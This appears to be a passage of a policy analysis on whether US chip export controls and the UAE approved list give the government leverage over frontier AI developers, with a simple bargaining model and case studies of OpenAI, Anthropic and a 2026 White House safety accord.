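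Tax law discourages this kind of reorganization too. If the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent, the United States taxes the parent as an American company unless about a quarter or more of the group's employees, assets and income are in the parent's home country. A fully built first phase of Stargate UAE would hold only about 8% of OpenAI's expected capacity at the end of 2027, so even a flagship foreign site probably wouldn't be enough to meet the asset requirement.

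If a developer did meet the test, its American shareholders would usually owe tax on their gains when they exchanged their shares. If taxable Americans owned half of a company worth $965 billion, and nearly all of that value was gain, they would owe about $97 billion at a 20% rate without having sold anything to pay it. The true figure would depend on who owns the shares and what they paid, but a board would have trouble recommending such a plan.

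Many employees might refuse to move. If the company kept a large office in San Francisco for them, it would remain subject to California law and American courts. BIS export rules also limit the help that American citizens may give to foreign military intelligence, wherever they work. Foreign researchers might welcome a move to London if the government again barred them from their own employer's models. Rozenshtein warns that lasting controls on weights would make it very hard for American companies to hire foreign talent, which is probably the strongest reason a developer could have for leaving.

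The company could also lose its favored treatment for chips, including the exclusion for US-headquartered buyers in five countries, and BIS could remove it from the UAE approved list.

There is no public sign that any American frontier developer has seriously considered moving its headquarters abroad, though companies could be discussing it privately. Stefanie Kam, who studies China at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Bloomberg in June that sweeping controls on models risked "pushing innovation offshore." Anthropic had more reason to leave that month than any other developer, but it responded by sending technical staff to Washington and offering the government earlier access to its models.

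## When fewer places to go give the US government more bargaining power

Anthropic couldn't have avoided the June 2026 order on its models by moving its servers, because the order covered foreign users everywhere. A developer can more easily avoid a condition that applies only to data centers in the United States by building its next cluster in another country, but export controls can make that more expensive. A small model shows how much bargaining power this gives the government and where the gain stops.

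### The developer's choice as a calculation

Suppose a developer values a US site for its next cluster at H and a foreign site at F. The US government attaches a condition to the US site, for example that outside inspectors may test every model trained there, and meeting it reduces the developer's payoff by c. The foreign site has no such condition, but its chips need an export license. Applying for the license reduces the payoff by d, mainly through delay, and BIS grants it with probability p. If BIS refuses, the developer builds in the US and accepts the condition.

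A developer that accepts the condition at once gets H − c. A developer that applies first gets, on average:

pF + (1 − p)(H − c) − d

It will accept at once if H − c is at least as large as this amount. Subtracting (1 − p)(H − c) from both sides leaves p(H − c) ≥ pF − d. Dividing by p and rearranging gives:

c ≤ H − F + d/p

The right side is the highest cost the government's condition can impose before the developer tries to go abroad. H − F is what the developer loses by using the worse site. d/p grows quickly as approval becomes unlikely, because the developer bears the cost of the delay even when it doesn't get the foreign site.

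The table uses the invented values H = 100, F = 90 and d = 2. The last column adds a second foreign site, worth 85, that needs no license.

| Chance of approval (p) | d/p | Ceiling if every foreign site needs a license | Ceiling with a license-free site worth 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 15 |

If a condition lowers the developer's payoff by 20 and the chance of approval is 0.1, accepting the condition leaves the developer with 80. Applying for a license is worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 80 − 2, or 79, so the developer accepts. If the license-free site were available, the developer would build there instead and get 85.

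### What a license-free site does to the ceiling

A developer can build at the license-free site without asking BIS, so it will never accept a home condition that costs more than 100 − 85, or 15. Refusing more licenses for the better site raises the highest cost the developer will accept only until the approval rate p falls to 0.4, when 10 + 2/p also equals 15. Refusing nine applications in ten instead of six would therefore give Washington no more bargaining power.

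Requiring a license for the best license-free country raises the ceiling only by the difference in value between that country and the next best. If Norway were worth 85 and India 84, a license requirement for Norway would raise the ceiling from 15 to 16. Under the November 2026 rule, American developers need no destination license for Norway, India, Japan, the United Kingdom or any EU country, so Washington would have to restrict many friendly countries at once to raise the ceiling by much.

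The July 2026 rule for the UAE probably reduced Washington's leverage over the eight companies on the approved list. They no longer face an application cost or a risk of refusal for a site in Abu Dhabi, so the ceiling falls to 10 at the table's values. If they still had to apply, it would be 12 with certain approval and 14 with a 50% chance of approval.

The value of a foreign site also depends on what the developer wants it for. No foreign site is likely to match the largest American ones before about 2028, so for a flagship training cluster H − F is large, and the government has a lot of bargaining power whether or not the chips need an export license. For a service aimed at customers in South Asia, a site in Abu Dhabi may be worth more than one in Texas. In that case F is greater than H, and the developer might go abroad even if the government attached no conditions to the home site.

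Unlike closing countries, the AI Diffusion Rule's 50% floor would have limited how much of its computing an American cloud company with universal approval could move abroad. A company that disliked a condition the US government imposed at home could have moved at most half, and the rest would have stayed subject to the condition. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, it gave up the export control most likely to have increased its bargaining power over a large developer.

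### Conditions tied to the company

Some conditions apply to a developer wherever it builds. Suppose that moving a cluster abroad frees the developer from only a share s of the condition's cost. The same steps as before give a new ceiling:

c ≤ (H − F + d/p) / s

If a license-free site sets the limit, the ceiling becomes 15/s, where s is the share of the cost the developer escapes by moving the cluster there. The ceiling is still 15 when s is 1, but rises to 75 when s is 0.2. When s is zero, moving the cluster gains the developer nothing, and the government's only limit is the point at which the developer would stop building or move the whole company.

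The order on Anthropic's models had an s at or near zero, as does California's SB 53. Controls on where chips may go add little to this kind of leverage, though they make moving the company somewhat less attractive, because a developer that left would lose its favored treatment in five countries.

### Older arguments about business that can leave

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that a landowner is tied to the country where the land lies, but an owner of capital can move it elsewhere to escape an intrusive or heavy tax. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), by the economist Albert Hirschman, treats the chance that capital will leave as a restraint on governments. A frontier developer has both kinds of wealth, since its buildings and power connections can't move but next year's chips can go almost anywhere.

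The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that businesses can influence policy without threatening to leave. Governments depend on private investment for jobs and growth, so officials drop policies that they expect to discourage it. If he was right, export controls can't solve the government's bargaining problem, because a developer can still build less at home, which hurts the officials who imposed conditions on it.

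Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, also political scientists, make the best argument on the other side in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks concentrate in a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Their cases were financial messaging and internet data, but the argument also fits advanced chips well. A developer that can't buy good chips outside American jurisdiction can't realistically leave it, even if a foreign government offers land and electricity.

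Jurisdiction gives the US government leverage only when BIS uses it, though, and BIS currently requires no destination license for Norway. A developer deciding today will give some weight to the chance that the rule will change, but probably less than it would give to a requirement already in force. Farrell and Newman also warn that states that fear being cut off will look for ways around the hub.

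In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), law professor Anu Bradford explains why some rules affect companies beyond a government's borders even when that government doesn't control supply. The European Union regulates companies that sell to its consumers. Unlike capital, those consumers mostly stay where they are, so a company can avoid the rules only by giving up sales to them. In the model's terms, s is close to zero.

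### Whether Washington would refuse a license

Officials choose p, though the model treats it as fixed. A threat to refuse works only if the developer believes it, and in the Gulf developers have good reasons to doubt it.

According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, Abu Dhabi had lobbied for easier access for years and has pledged to invest more than $1 trillion in the United States. Refusing to let an American developer send chips to Abu Dhabi would embarrass an ally that Washington had just rewarded for its support against Iran.

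The second is competition with China. An administration that accepts the Middle East Institute's case for expanding overseas will find it hard to withhold chips from American companies. The institute also wants a standard timeline from approval to delivery, which would reduce d and therefore some of the leverage that uncertainty creates.

Lost sales are a weaker reason for doubt. A one-gigawatt site would need about $14 billion worth of chips at the price reported for Humain's, but Nvidia could sell those chips to someone else as long as demand exceeds supply.

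Officials can threaten delay more easily than refusal because they can always say that a review is still going on. In the model, raising the cost of delay from 2 to 5 lifts the ceiling from 12 to 15 even if approval is certain, the same effect as refusing six applications in ten. The Export Control Reform Act discourages this tactic but doesn't forbid it. In the text on GovInfo, Congress says that licensing decisions should generally take about 30 days and that applicants should be able to learn their applications' status. The 30 days are only a "sense of Congress," which doesn't bind BIS.

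### Rival developers and approval by name

How much a delay hurts a developer also depends on how fast its competitors are building. The largest AI site has been doubling in capacity about every seven months. At that rate, if a developer waits seven months for a license, its cluster will be half as large compared with the largest site as it would have been without the delay.

The government can usually impose stricter conditions on the whole industry than on a single company before any developer would rather leave. If only one developer has to undergo outside inspections, its customers can switch to a competitor while it waits for the inspectors, whereas inspecting every developer gives none of them an advantage.

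However, when Washington approves companies by name, its threat to refuse one company is more believable than a threat against a whole country. Keeping chips out of the whole UAE would offend an ally. If BIS instead took one developer off the approved list, Microsoft or Oracle could rent the space, so the Emirati landlord would still have a tenant and Nvidia would still make the sale. Microsoft took over capacity meant for OpenAI in Norway in a similar way, though for commercial reasons.

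The government could also use the list to reward a company that cooperates. Because BIS published no criteria for choosing the first eight, outsiders would have trouble telling a reward from an ordinary decision. The lack of criteria would also make it easier for a company to claim it had been punished.

A company that lost its place on the list could still build in Norway or India. To prevent that, BIS would have to send chip suppliers a letter requiring a license for sales to that one customer, as it did with Nvidia's H20. Using such a letter to punish an American company for refusing inspections would be hard to defend as a measure about the chips, and the company would have a strong reason to sue.

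### Money already spent

The economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) how a foreign investor's bargaining position weakens over time, which he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a company builds a mine, the host government offers it good terms. Once the mine is running, the company can't move it, so the government can raise taxes or ask for a share.

Stargate UAE could face the same pressure. After the buildings are finished, the Emirati government could ask OpenAI for more computing time or more control over security. A developer that expects this will value the foreign site less from the start, which lets the US government set stricter conditions on building at home. But chips lose their value much faster than mines do, so the host government has to keep the developer willing to install new ones and the US government willing to allow their export.

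Money already spent ties developers to American sites in the same way. Anthropic can't move its buildings at New Carlisle, and moving the installed chips would put them out of use for months, so a new condition on existing sites would be hard to escape at first. These ties would weaken quickly, because developers add capacity so fast that most of the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. A developer that put all its new chips abroad would have most of its computing capacity there within a year or two, if foreign sites could be ready that fast.

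### What export law allows as a condition

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the government should use export controls for national security and foreign policy. Requiring models trained on the exported chips to pass tests of whether they help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would fit those purposes. It would be much harder to connect the export to a condition on models that the developer trains in Texas, on chips that never left the country.

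BIS has already attached one condition about models to chip sales. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's summary of the January 2026 policy, an applicant whose buyer rents out computing must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users that BIS doesn't know about. A US-headquartered testing laboratory with no financial stake in the buyer must also review every shipment before export. These terms are aimed at China's military rather than at unsafe models, but they show that a license can cover what the buyer trains and require an outside inspector.

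The act bars BIS from charging a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application. The Trump administration has tested this limit twice.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Several former officials questioned whether this was legal, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), a trade news service. A BIS official told the news service that the licenses didn't include the arrangement as a condition. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, asked the administration what authority it had to demand a share of revenue.

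The administration changed how it collects its share when it allowed H200 sales to China. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains that the government now collects 25% as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for a security review in the United States. ArentFox Schiff suggests that this method may not break the ban on license fees. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that the payment is still an illegal fee and a tax that Congress never approved, and that it may violate the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

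The tariff method wouldn't work for most Gulf projects. Chips for Abu Dhabi can ship directly from Asia without entering the United States, so no tariff is due. The government could collect one only if BIS required the chips to pass through the United States first, as it does for H200s going to China.

The fee ban probably doesn't prevent BIS from asking a developer to promise to allow safety testing, because that promise isn't a payment. Requiring the developer to pay for the government's testing in order to get a license would come much closer to violating the ban.

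Developers would have trouble challenging a condition in court. The act exempts BIS's decisions from the general law on how agencies make rules, including its section on court review. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but judges usually defer to the government on national security. The government can use even a condition of doubtful legality as leverage, because the company needs its chips long before a court would rule.

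### OpenAI and Europe, 2023

Developers have threatened to leave a jurisdiction, or considered it, often enough to test some of this. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the EU's draft AI Act would overregulate systems like his, according to the German broadcaster DW (2023). His position was that OpenAI would have to pull out of Europe if it couldn't comply, according to the German AI news site The Decoder (2023). Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

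Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the act, said that lawmakers wouldn't be "blackmailed by American companies." Another member, Sergey Lagodinsky, thought Altman might influence individual governments but not the plans in Brussels. The act passed in 2024 with obligations for the largest general-purpose models.

Altman's threat to leave Europe was weak for the reason Bradford gives. The act applied to anyone selling to Europeans, so OpenAI could escape it only by giving up a market of about 500 million people, probably to Google. Moving data centers out of Europe would not have exempted the company. His retreat suggests that the threat added little to OpenAI's lobbying, though the lobbying itself may have influenced the final text.

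### OpenAI and California, 2025

The California case produced the most detailed safety commitments that any government has obtained from a frontier developer as part of a deal. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a conventional company with shareholders. California's attorney general could object because he supervises charities, and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving the state if it obstructed the change, which would put $19 billion of funding at risk. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move.

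The following month Altman assured the attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the company would stay and grow in California, according to Asianet Newsable, which relayed another Wall Street Journal report. Bonta then agreed not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what each side got:

- OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties, and must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to move them.
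- The nonprofit's safety committee can require protective measures, "up to and including halting the release of models," even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the for-profit company.
- On safety and security, the for-profit board may consider only the company's mission, and not the interests of shareholders.
- Senior managers will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
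- The nonprofit will repay the reasonable cost of experts whom the attorney general hires to review a major transaction.

Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco courts, and neither can end the agreement alone.

Moving its headquarters out of California would have gained OpenAI little. The California attorney general's authority covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, so it would still have applied if OpenAI had moved to Texas. OpenAI is also a Delaware company, and Delaware's attorney general was reviewing the same plan. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, also credits the two officials with OpenAI's earlier decision to drop its proposal to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

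The deal gave the state less than the list suggests. The safety committee had had its powers since September 2024, so the agreement mostly protects an existing arrangement. OpenAI has to give notice of a move but doesn't need permission. Critics told CalMatters, in an article KPBS republished as *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), that the nonprofit had only nominal control and that the business had many ways around it.

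Still, the talk of leaving doesn't seem to have weakened the state's position much. OpenAI offered a promise to stay, and Bonta got safety commitments in the same agreement. He had leverage because OpenAI needed a decision from him that no other jurisdiction could make.

### Britain's offer to Anthropic, 2026

After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Britain tried to attract more of the company's business. The Straits Times' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT reports* described proposals for a larger London office and a stock listing in both Britain and the US, which officials planned to put to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late May. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reported that London's mayor also wrote to Amodei to invite the company to the city. Anthropic had about 200 employees in Britain.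 The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (2026) reported that the company was expanding there by April 18.

Neither proposal included a large data center or a move of the parent company. A dual listing would have given Anthropic British shareholders without moving its headquarters. There is no public evidence that Anthropic used the offer as a threat in its dispute with the Pentagon.

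The order of June 2026 then showed how little protection a friendly host country could provide. Keir Starmer's government asked Washington to exempt Britain and was told there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). British users regained access to the models only at the end of the month, when Washington lifted the controls for everyone. If Anthropic had already moved half its researchers to London, those who were not American would have needed a license to use their own company's models there.

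### Softer terms without a threat to leave

Developers got a better result that spring by staying and objecting. A draft executive order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review powerful new models. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that President Trump postponed the signing over concerns about the policy, then signed an order less than two weeks later. PPC Land, a marketing news site, compared the two texts and found that the signed order cut the review period to 30 days. It quoted a consultant who attributed the delay to industry pushback, including from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser.

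This fits Lindblom's account better than the model above. The administration wanted the industry to grow, people close to the president warned that the draft would slow it down, and the terms changed before any company had to accept or refuse them. Nobody had to price a site in Norway or apply for a license. Even the strictest chip controls would have given officials no extra leverage in that argument.

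The reviews that followed are hard to judge because the government hasn't published their terms. On September 9, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates asked Trump to release the voluntary framework for the reviews. If the framework offers developers anything in exchange for cooperating, outsiders can't see it.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, and Trump called it "morally binding." It asks each company for four layers of control:

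- systems that monitor what its models can do during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those systems work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and the text sets no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and tests, at least until the signers agree on standards. OpenAI's nonprofit board already had a safety committee with the power to halt releases, and California's attorney general can hold the company to that arrangement. The accord covers six companies instead of one, but it gives no one a comparable power and has no court to enforce it.

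IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes long passages from the accord, none of which mention chip exports. According to the quoted text, the accord's steps might later become law, but nothing in it makes a license or a place on the UAE approved list depend on those steps.

Comparing the signers with that list also gives no sign of a trade. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the six and notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing.

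| Companies | On the UAE approved list | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Oracle | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Nvidia | No | Yes |

Half the companies on the list didn't sign the accord, and the timing also suggests that the exemption wasn't a reward for signing. BIS exempted the eight companies from UAE licensing on July 10, about eleven weeks before the White House asked developers for safeguards. In the Federal Register, BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's military and commercial ties and its export enforcement, and didn't mention how the American companies test their models. BIS could still have used the list as a threat, since it can amend the list without notice, but no public account of the accord mentions such a threat.

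No published chip approval has required a frontier developer to make a safety commitment in return. Private terms may exist, because license applications are confidential. The clearest exchange on the public record is the promises Anthropic made before the Commerce Department lifted the June 2026 order. In that case, the government was withholding permission to distribute a finished model, and Anthropic needed that permission wherever it kept its chips.

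Anthropic's case is the best evidence that the two tracks have stayed separate. It had made those promises by June 30, but BIS left it off the UAE list published ten days later. It signed the accord in September and was still not on the list in early November. Microsoft kept its place on the list without signing anything. Anthropic may never have asked to be added, since it can rent capacity in the UAE from Microsoft.
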